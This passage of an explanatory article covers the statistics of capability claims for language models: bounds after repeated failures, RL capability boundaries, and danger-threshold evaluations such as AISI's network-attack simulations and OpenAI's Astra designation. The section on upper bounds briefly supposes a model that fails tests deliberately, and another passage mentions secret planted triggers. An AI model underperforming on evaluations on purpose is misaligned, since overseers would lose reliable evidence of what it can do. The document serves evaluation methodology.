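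*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger jump on programming tasks, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, the model was tested on new combinations of features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. It passed every test on 60% to 70% of these combined tasks, up from near zero. On tasks with a different kind of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly, its success rate stayed near zero.

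However, the combinations were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had been trained on a huge amount of text and code, which may have included simulations with several of these features. The results show a large gain in reliability, and the boundary very likely expanded at a threshold such as 10%, but a score near zero doesn't establish that the starting model's p was zero.

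A model that learns two skills separately can't always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time, and then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the combined problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that mathematics differs from coding in this respect because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new idea. This seems plausible, but low accuracy after training doesn't prove inability any more than low accuracy before training does.

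In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked at the form of a model's solutions as well as their correctness. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and sorted the model's expressions by the order of their operations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements it hadn't seen in training. It learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones. This is better evidence that the model recombined skills than a pass@k score, which doesn't distinguish one correct expression from another.

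But random guessing also has a relatively high success rate in Countdown. If a puzzle requires all four of its numbers and allows the four basic operations, only 7,680 expressions are possible. A program that picks one at random would solve any solvable puzzle, on average, at least once every 7,680 attempts. An arrangement that is absent from training can therefore be easy to find by chance.

The invented algebraic systems that Wang and colleagues used come closer to a proper control, although 128 failures per problem did not rule out a p of about 2%. Researchers could strengthen such a design by measuring the individual steps. If a base model performs each of five necessary steps correctly 1% of the time, independently of the others, its p on the whole chain is about one in ten billion. A few thousand samples per step would be enough to estimate each step's success rate, far fewer than sampling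 the whole chain would take. The resulting estimate for the chain would be too low if the model had a shortcut, or if success on one step made success on the next more likely.

### Limits set by the task

Sometimes we can work out the probability of success from the structure of a task, without any sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would have no successes to use. But if we treat the output as random, the probability of that code is 2^−256.

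Researchers have tested methods that don't need to find a success. They gave small language models random inputs and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and used about 4.3 billion random inputs to determine the true values. Extrapolating from the models' internal activations did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. These probabilities come from varying the input, so the methods would need changes to estimate the success probability p for a fixed problem.

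For models that use tools, the argument can be based on what a model has to look up. Zhai and colleagues argue that a model limited to one search can't answer a bridge question, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, however many attempts it gets.

However, the model may remember the director from its training or guess a common nationality. A search for "film director born" might also find the right biography without the director's name, because the search tool ranks only ten paragraphs for each question by the words they share with the query. Any of these would give the model a p above zero with one search.

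Zhai and colleagues also tested the models without searches, which shows how often memory or guessing is enough. But failures in that test can't show that memory or guessing never works, which is the problem the structural argument was meant to avoid.

Invented facts would close the loophole much better. Researchers could put a random key in one document and make the answer a random six-digit code in a second document, which the model can retrieve only with that key. A model limited to one search would have to guess the code, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right on each attempt.

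Even then, the argument would apply to both the base model and the trained one. In the main comparison by Zhai and colleagues, both models could search up to five times, so nothing in the task prevented the base model from making the second search. A structural argument can show that training took a model past its former boundary only if the base model lacked something the task requires, such as a fact that first appeared in the later training. When both models have the same tools and information, the base model may just be unlikely to use them well, and we would have to measure how unlikely.

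## Claims that a model has reached a danger threshold

A claim that a model has reached a written danger threshold, such as the ability to break into a company's network unaided, doesn't depend on what an earlier model could do. If the threshold is being able to do the task at all, a lower bound on the model's capability is enough to prove the claim, and one verified success provides that bound.

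Showing that a model has not reached a danger threshold requires an upper bound on p, its probability of success. If the threshold is any p above zero, one success shows that the model has reached it, but no finite number of failures can show that it hasn't. If the threshold is a rate, such as succeeding at least half the time, one success doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

Even a clear success on a test may not show that a model has crossed a danger threshold if the test differs from the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that thresholds can be fairly abstract, so evaluators often have to use substitutes. For example, they can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they can instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. If it does, the developer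 can still argue that the real task is harder.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

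Those three successes prove that the model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7% to 65%. If a threshold required success at least half the time, the result wouldn't show whether the model had reached it, because a model with p = 0.5 would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that p is above 50% would take nine successes in ten attempts.

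"First model to finish" is a claim about recorded attempts. No earlier model had more than ten attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and four had only five. Three of those four had more total attempts than Mythos Preview, but most of their attempts stopped at 10 million tokens.

| Model | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens | Completed | 95% limits on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
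| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | below 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | below 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 0 | below 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 | below 45% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 5 | 0 | below 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0 | below 45% |

Opus 4.6 might therefore finish the attack one time in four. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten, which gives a p-value of 0.21, so the completions alone don't show that Mythos Preview is better. Partial progress is better evidence, since Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The difference between Mythos Preview and the older models as a group is much clearer. The older models failed all 40 attempts at the full budget, which gives a p-value of 0.006 when compared with Mythos Preview's three successes in ten.

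AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, which is the right wording for a lower bound. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also expected better results with more than 100 million tokens per attempt.

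Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment at a power plant or similar site. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A conclusion in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date within weeks.

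The extra training may well have helped, but these results don't establish that it did. The improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones has a p-value of 0.37. On Cooling Tower, a checkpoint that succeeded one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so the newer checkpoint's successes prove that it can do the task but don't prove that the older one couldn't.

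### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

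On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and the judgment of experts, but gave no scores. By August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

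"Cannot rule out" means that no upper bound has been established. Read literally, the phrase would apply to almost any model, since failures never rule out a small p. It was informative here because OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. The August statement meant that OpenAI no longer trusted the case that Astra had not reached Critical, but OpenAI did not claim that it had.

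OpenAI acted on the statement anyway. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring Astra for risky actions, and paused internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. A developer that waited for proof would have gone without those precautions for another 25 days.

On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and described some of its successes:

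- It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training.
- On a newer internal set of 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine, it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Against a hardened browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.
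- In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The last two are strong evidence, because running commands on the host and gaining full control are easy to verify. If the threshold required only one such attack on a hardened system, they would show that the model had crossed it, however many earlier attempts had failed. But the first condition requires attacks on many systems, and OpenAI's examples cover one browser and one operating system. It also requires that no human intervene, whereas experts led these assessments and OpenAI describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard. A complete attack on an organization's network would be better evidence for the second condition, but none of the examples is one.

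OpenAI presents the designation as a judgment based on its whole investigation, and these examples make that judgment reasonable. The successes give a lower bound on what Astra can do, but OpenAI still had to decide whether success on a few systems was enough to infer success on "many".

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser engine and a mobile phone. However, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

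Failures in Irregular's tests don't disprove the successes in OpenAI's. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", and a browser attack that worked in Irregular's test had the sandbox switched off. The failures on Elite challenges don't establish a clear limit either, because Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, which is only a rough guide to how hard they are for a model. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

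### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats "not reached" as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀ and starts by assuming that the model's success rate p is at least p₀. The evaluator may conclude that the capability is absent, meaning that p is below p₀, only if as few successes as were observed would be unlikely at a rate of p₀.

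With p₀ = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 straight failures are enough to conclude that the true success rate is below the threshold, by the same arithmetic as the bound after a run of failures. But a single success makes this test inconclusive, and a model with a true rate of 0.1%, well below the threshold, will still succeed at least once in 299 attempts about 26% of the time. The test's power, which is its chance of reaching the conclusion when the conclusion is true, is therefore about 74% for such a model. Allowing one success raises the power to 92% but requires 473 attempts. Allowing two raises it to 97% and requires 628.

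Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. After every attempt, the test compares two possible success rates, such as 0.1% and 1%. With these rates, each failure makes 0.1% slightly more plausible relative to 1%, and each success makes it ten times less plausible. The evaluator declares the capability absent when the results are 20 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and stops without declaring it absent when they are 20 times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%.

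In this example, the test ends after 332 failures if there are no successes, and a single success adds about 254 to the number of failures required. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes roughly 420 attempts on average, a third fewer than the 628 that a fixed test with similar power needs, because many runs contain no success and stop early. The sequential test doesn't save attempts compared with the simple 299-failure test, but it can still reach the same conclusion after an occasional success.

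A threshold test often covers several capabilities, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for testing them together. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level among the capabilities, as it does among problems on a benchmark. With ten capabilities and p₀ = 1%, it requires 528 straight failures on each. The Simes correction is less strict when all the tests point the same way. Procedures based on it accept all ten conclusions if each test passes at the 5% level, which requires 299 straight failures per capability.

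The lower figure makes sense if the developer will claim "not reached" only when all ten tests pass. That claim is false if even one capability is present, but the test for that capability has at most a 5% chance of missing it. The developer needs the stricter correction if it reports each capability separately and announces whichever ones pass.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is plausible because an evaluation with ten attempts, for instance, cannot show that p is below 1%. Even if all ten attempts fail, p could be as high as 26%, which the evaluator can calculate before running any of them.

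### Averages and worst cases

Some safety claims cover a whole range of prompts or tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when testing part of such a range can support a conclusion about all of it.

Finite sampling can often show that a model's average performance has reached a danger threshold. If an evaluator draws tasks at random from the relevant range, about 740 are enough to estimate the model's average score to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. This holds for any model because it depends only on the tasks being drawn at random.

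Averages for many different settings are harder. A model might serve 1,000 groups of users, each with its own mix of questions. If the mixes have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of groups. But if each group draws its questions evenly from half of one shared question bank, the evaluator can test questions from the whole bank and reweight the results for each group, much as importance sampling does. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that the number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In general, they show that

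n = O((1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²)

tests are enough, where m is the number of groups, ε is the permitted error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and V measures how badly the best single source of test questions matches the groups. In the shared-bank example, V is at most 1.

The guarantee assumes that the evaluator knows each group's mix of questions. This is a serious limitation in danger testing, because nobody has a list of the prompts that future attackers will use.

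The main result for worst-case claims, such as "no prompt will make the model do this", is negative. The proof uses a program that reads a string of n bits and outputs 1 whenever the input triggers the forbidden behavior. Half of the time no input triggers it, and otherwise one hidden block of inputs at a random position does. An evaluator who misses the block sees the same results in both cases, so they can't tell which program they are testing.

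There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If the hidden block contains 2,001 of them, an evaluator who tests 137 million inputs has less than a 25% chance of hitting it. If those tests are chosen at random and none produces a forbidden output, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 46 million inputs produce one. That is an excellent bound on the average, but it leaves room for roughly 24,000 dangerous inputs, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

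The theorem covers simple circuits tested from the outside. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar limits for language models but don't prove them. They also give an exception, a class of functions in which any two disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose any error. Real models probably fall between these cases. Similar prompts often produce similar behavior, which makes a perfectly hidden block less likely, but someone who plants a secret trigger in a model is trying to create one. To certify a worst case, an evaluator has to justify some assumption about how untested prompts relate to tested ones.

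### Upper bounds for decisions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do, since better prompts, tools or further training might turn failures into successes. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws. With new tools and instructions from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several. More samples under the original conditions would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown how much the new tools and instructions could raise it.

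A lower bound also tends to reveal a crossing late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a series of tests that places an AI system on a single scale of danger and reports the highest level that any test detected. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with a detection rate of k per point on the scale, the chance that they have detected a crossing is 1 − e^(−kd) when the system is d points past the threshold. That chance is zero at the moment of crossing. With k = 0.1, the reported level is on average ten points too low, and the chance of detection doesn't reach 95% until the system is 30 points past the threshold.

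The model simplifies a great deal, because real dangers don't lie on one scale and evaluators don't know k. But it gives a precise meaning to a safety margin. If the developer acts when the reported level comes within 30 points of the threshold, there is a 95% chance that it will have acted by the time the system reaches the threshold.

Such margins are part of the reply to Barnett and Thiergart. A decision about safeguards rarely requires proof that p is zero. It may be enough to show that p is below a stated rate, with some room for error, when the model is tested with tools and prompts at least as good as an attacker's. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for human misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, as long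 as nobody steals the model.

The success rate a developer can accept depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose an attacker can make 100 attempts and the developer wants the chance of any success to be below 10%. Then p must be below about 0.105%, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,844 straight failures. The evaluator needs about 28 failures for each attempt the attacker can make, however many that is. At 100 million tokens per attempt, as in AISI's simulations, 2,844 attempts would use about 284 billion tokens.

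Developers therefore look for arguments that take less work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which covers practice among large AI companies, describes three. A developer can show that a model scores below an older one already judged safe. It can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that an attacker would need and couldn't easily get elsewhere. Or it can simulate a large part of the attack, for example by giving novices a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without the model's help.

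Testing bottleneck skills separately can take far fewer samples than testing a whole attack. If an attack needs three separate skills, and the model's success rate on each is below 10% and independent of the others, its success rate on the whole attack is below 0.1%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 39 straight failures on each skill, or 117 in all, compared with 2,995 straight failures on the full attack. But the argument fails if the attacker can supply one of the skills or the model finds a way around it. It also assumes independence, and successes on different skills may well be positively correlated.

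These arguments become weaker as the model gets closer to the threshold. AISI considers an argument from inability good evidence if the system's capability is low enough and the developer explains why the tests were sufficient, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. If a model can't complete the first few steps of a simulated attack, better tools are unlikely to let it finish. But a model that regularly completes 22 of 32 steps could finish after a modest improvement in tools, a larger token budget or a few more weeks of training.

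Barnett and Thiergart's objection is hardest to answer for a model that acts on its own. An attacker has to elicit the model's abilities, and evaluators can try to do this better than an attacker would, but a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. It might also fail tests deliberately, and those failures would not show what it is unable to do. A confidence bound can therefore support a decision about misuse under conditions like those of the test, but only with separate evidence that the model was trying to succeed.

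## How to state the limit in an analysis

If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, we can report those failures and calculate an upper bound on p, its probability of solving the problem on a single attempt. An abstract can easily overstate this result as "cannot solve", which is justified only if the failures rule out every value of p that would count as "can solve".

The table lists claims that researchers often want to make, in rough order from weakest to strongest.

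| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved the problem at least once | One correct answer that a sound verifier accepts | How often it would succeed |
| The model didn't solve the problem in n samples | The n failures and the settings that produced them | Whether the next sample would succeed |
| p is below 1% | 299 straight failures on one problem, or 757 on each of 100 | Whether p is zero or merely small |
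| Training raised p by at least 5 points | A confidence interval for the rise that lies wholly above 5 points | Whether p crossed any particular threshold |
| The trained model solves more of these problems in k attempts | The same k for both models, and a test on the discordant problems | Whether the base model would catch up with more attempts |
| Training moved p from below 1% to above 10% | An upper bound under 1% for the base model and a lower bound over 10% for the trained one | Whether the base model could ever solve the problem |
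| The base model can't solve the problem at any budget | A proof that every correct answer has a probability of zero | Nothing, under those settings |

The order is rough, because p can rise on one problem without the total over many problems rising, and the reverse can also happen. But the step to the last row is much bigger than the others. Enough samples can support any of the other claims, while the last usually holds only if truncation or a length limit blocks every correct answer.

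### "Truly beyond boundary"

*REIN* trains a model to answer "I don't know" when none of 16 sampled answers to a question is correct. The paper calls the resulting boundary "empirical, policy-relative" and warns that it isn't an oracle label of which knowledge is missing from the model's parameters. This caveat is right because more samples could include a correct answer, which would move the question back inside the boundary.

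The paper's own evaluation is less careful. To check whether the trained model abstains on the right questions, it draws 64 samples per question and labels a question "truly beyond boundary" if none contains the correct answer. The paper calls this an oracle evaluation. Sixty-four failures are better evidence than 16, but the same caveat applies.

The label "truly beyond boundary" affects how a reader understands the results. It means that none of the 64 samples for a question was correct, which was true of 82.6% of the GSM8K questions on which the model abstained. More samples might produce correct answers to some of these questions but couldn't remove any correct answers already found, so the figure could only stay the same or fall.

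### Two versions of one finding

Wu and colleagues described the same result in two ways. An earlier version of their paper concludes that the shrinkage of "empirical support" generally outweighs its expansion, and that RLVR is a "precision enhancer, not capability expander". The fifth version counts the questions that gain or lose a verified success at the stated sampling budgets. Both versions report 36 gains and 163 losses for the first ProRL model.

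The earlier wording also has a technical problem because it defines support as the set of correct completions (whole written answers) whose probability is above a small threshold. The base model's answers to mathematics questions average about 10,400 tokens, so any exact wording has a tiny probability, even on a question the model always gets right. Taken literally, the definition excludes practically every long solution from the support of both models. The counts were always of questions, and the fifth version describes them that way.

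The dice puzzle task shows why it helps to state the sampling budget. The earlier version classifies the task as expansion. The fifth version classifies it as preservation and reports that the base model solved every question within 8,192 attempts. A claim that ProRL solved more dice questions than the base model within 2,048 attempts would not have needed correction.

The fifth version also acknowledges that repeating the sampling would change which questions count as solved, and that even rare verifier errors can matter at large budgets. Its description of the losses as lost access to solutions is still a little too strong, because even 8,192 failures don't rule out a small positive p.

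### Rewriting a sentence

On the questions that need two dependent searches, Zhai and colleagues write that "RL expands the capability boundary by 5 problems with only 1 regression." Their definition of expansion requires solving problems that the base model can't solve at any sampling budget, but they based the count on 64 attempts per question.

The slip is in their account of the metric. They first consider the case where k equals n, the number of attempts made. The estimate is then 1 if the model succeeded at least once and 0 if it never did, and they call this the indicator of whether the model is capable of solving the problem. But it shows only whether any of the n attempts succeeded. They then use this case to motivate a definition of the boundary in which k goes to infinity.

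A version that stays within the evidence might read:

> Each model made 64 attempts at each of 100 bridge questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the trained model missed. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The base model's success probability on each of those five questions could be as high as 11%.

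The last figure is 11%, not the usual 4.6% for 64 failures, because these five questions were selected from 100 based on their results. The bound therefore has to hold for all 100 at once.

The experiment may support a stronger claim than the rewritten passage makes. If the trained model was right in half of its attempts on some of the five questions, Zhai and colleagues could say that training raised p on those questions from below 12% to well above it. They would need to report the number of successes on each question, not just the number of questions solved.

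### Estimates, intervals and forecasts

Claims about budgets larger than the one tested need different wording again. Singh and Singh, who proved that n samples per problem generally can't determine pass@k beyond n, recommend that researchers separate what they measured from what the data allow and from what a fitted model predicts. Their results for Llama-3-8B on MATH can be written in all three ways:

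| Type of statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | After 16 attempts per problem, 33.1% of the problems remain unsolved. |
| Identified interval | After 1,000 attempts, between 0.09% and 16.8% would remain unsolved, given the counts from 16. |
| Model-based forecast | If p follows a Beta distribution across problems, 8.7% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the counts from 64. |

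Estimating pass@k directly requires at least k samples per problem. The identified interval contains every pass@k value that fits the counts, but it leaves out sampling error, so analysts should state whether the interval they report includes it.

For a forecast, Singh and Singh ask researchers to name the model they fitted and report how well it predicted held-out results. They accept that a power law or a Beta distribution can be useful if it predicts well. But a fitted tail exponent is part of the forecast, even though papers often present it as something found in the data.

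They also do not infer that p is zero from a count of zero. Any forecast has to handle problems with a count of zero somehow, and analysts should report how, since the choice changed one of their failure rates by more than three points.

Separating observations from forecasts is useful in boundary disputes because the forecasts are often unlabelled. If a researcher writes that a base model's curve has levelled off and more samples wouldn't help, the first claim describes data and the second is a forecast. The forecast deserves the same scrutiny as a fitted curve, and testing it with more samples would be better still.

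### A plan for 100 problems

Suppose a team wants to show that training made some of 100 problems solvable. It first has to define when the base model "could not" solve a problem. Suppose it chooses p below 1% as the definition and accepts a 5% chance of making this claim wrongly about any problem in the set.

Dividing the 5% among 100 problems leaves 0.05% for each. The number of straight failures needed is then

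n = ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 756.3

or 757 per problem. Testing the base model this thoroughly on the whole set would take 75,700 answers. Most of them would go to problems that the base model solves easily or that neither model ever solves, so it is cheaper to screen first.

Before any sampling, the team should fix the prompt, temperature, token limit, tools and rules for extracting answers. Singh and Singh stress that changing any part of this pipeline changes the quantity being measured, so failures under different prompts can't simply be added together. The settings also have to give the base model a fair chance. When Wu and colleagues tested palindrome puzzles, the base model often put spaces between the letters, and they had to remove the spaces so that the verifier could judge the string. Without that step, 757 failures could have given a valid bound on the chance of a correctly formatted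 answer but little evidence of whether the model could make palindromes.

The screening stage draws 64 answers per problem from each model, or 12,800 in all. If the trained model's p on a problem is 10%, it has a more than 99% chance of solving that problem at least once in 64 attempts, so this stage would miss few large gains. Suppose it finds ten problems that only the trained model solved. Someone should then read the trained model's correct answers to them and discard any that were guesses.

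The team then draws new answers for the ten problems and ignores the old ones. Because the new answers weren't used to choose the problems, the correction only has to cover ten claims, which leaves 0.5% for each. To meet that threshold, the base model must fail 528 times in a row on each problem, or 5,280 times in all.

The trained model needs a retest as well. A move in p from 0.9% to 1.1% would cross a 1% threshold, but few people would call it a new ability, so the team could require the trained model's p to be above 10%. At the same 0.5% error rate, the model passes if it gets at least 19 of 100 answers correct. A model with a p of 30% would pass more than 99% of the time. Each test can use the full 0.5% error rate because the team claims a crossing only if both tests pass. If the claim is false, at least one test should fail, and that test passes by mistake at most 0.5% of the time.

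The whole study takes 19,080 answers, about a quarter of what the base model alone would have needed without screening. If seven of the ten problems pass, the team can write that, under the stated settings, training moved p from below 1% to above 10% on seven of the 100 problems, with at most a 5% chance that any of the seven is wrong. The team shouldn't say that the other 93 didn't cross, because the plan can miss real crossings.

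Some misses happen at the retest, where a base model with a p of 0.1%, well under the threshold, has only a 59% chance of failing 528 times in a row. The team can reduce these misses by deciding in advance to allow one success in 740 answers, which gives the same protection against false claims and raises the chance of passing to 83%. Other misses happen during screening, where a base model with a p of 0.5% has a 27% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, which would remove that problem from the list. To avoid this, the team could also retest problems that the base model solved once or twice and the trained model solved often.

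### Whether caution rules out every boundary claim

An analysis that follows these rules can still claim that a model gained an ability. Under the plan, the claim is that the base model would need more than 100 attempts per success on average and the trained model fewer than ten, which most readers would recognise as a new ability. The rules exclude only the claim that the base model couldn't solve a problem at any budget, because some tiny p always remains possible.

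The plan also requires few attempts by current standards. Zhai and colleagues drew 64 attempts per question under each of five search limits. For two models and 100 questions, that comes to 64,000 attempts, more than three times as many as the plan uses. They spread those attempts evenly over questions and search limits, whereas the plan puts nearly all of its later sampling into the few problems that could show a gain.

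A better objection is that 1% is arbitrary, and that a team could choose whichever threshold makes its model look best. Fixing the threshold before sampling prevents the team from doing this. To make the threshold less arbitrary, the team can base it on how many answers a user could realistically check. It can also publish the counts for each problem so that readers with other needs can apply their own threshold.

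The critic is right that very low thresholds are impractical to test by sampling. If "could not" means a success rate p below 0.01%, each of the ten retests needs about 53,000 straight failures, for a total of roughly 530,000 answers. Few teams will collect that many, and they would do better to withhold a skill from the training data or measure the separate steps of a task. If they can do neither, they can report the bound they reached and leave out the word "cannot".
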